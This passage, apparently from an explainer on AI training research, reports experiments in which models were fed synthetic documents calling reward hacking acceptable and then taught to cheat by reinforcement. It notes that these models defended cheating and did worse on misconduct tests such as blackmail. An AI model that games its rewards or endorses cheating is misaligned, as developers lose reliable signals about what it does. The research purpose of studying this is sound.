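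Developers can also change the bias on purpose. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 19,000 artificial documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. They then used reinforcement to teach it to cheat. The resulting model used this kind of moral reasoning much more often than the original. Neither the documents alone nor the cheating alone had a comparable effect.

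### What a model says and what it learns

In their main experiment, Jose and Stastny tried to use documents in place of an inoculation prompt. They gave the model about 56,000 documents explaining that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed convinced. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own attempts to cheat.

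After learning to cheat, the models that had read the documents behaved worse than those that had not, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. If their stated view had governed how they generalised, cheating should have affected their other behaviour no more than it did after inoculation. Part of the increase in scores was present before reinforcement, mostly in the blackmail test, but the models also scored worse on every other measure after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked reward hacking to bad conduct, and that the documents changed what the model said about cheating without breaking this link. The documents may even have strengthened it.

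We therefore can't identify a model's inductive hypothesis by asking what it believes. Unlike the candidate who ticked B without believing it, this model did express a belief, but the belief did not predict how its behaviour would change.

The experiment used only one model, and the documents contained about 200 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that more documents, or documents about the specific ways of cheating, might have worked better.
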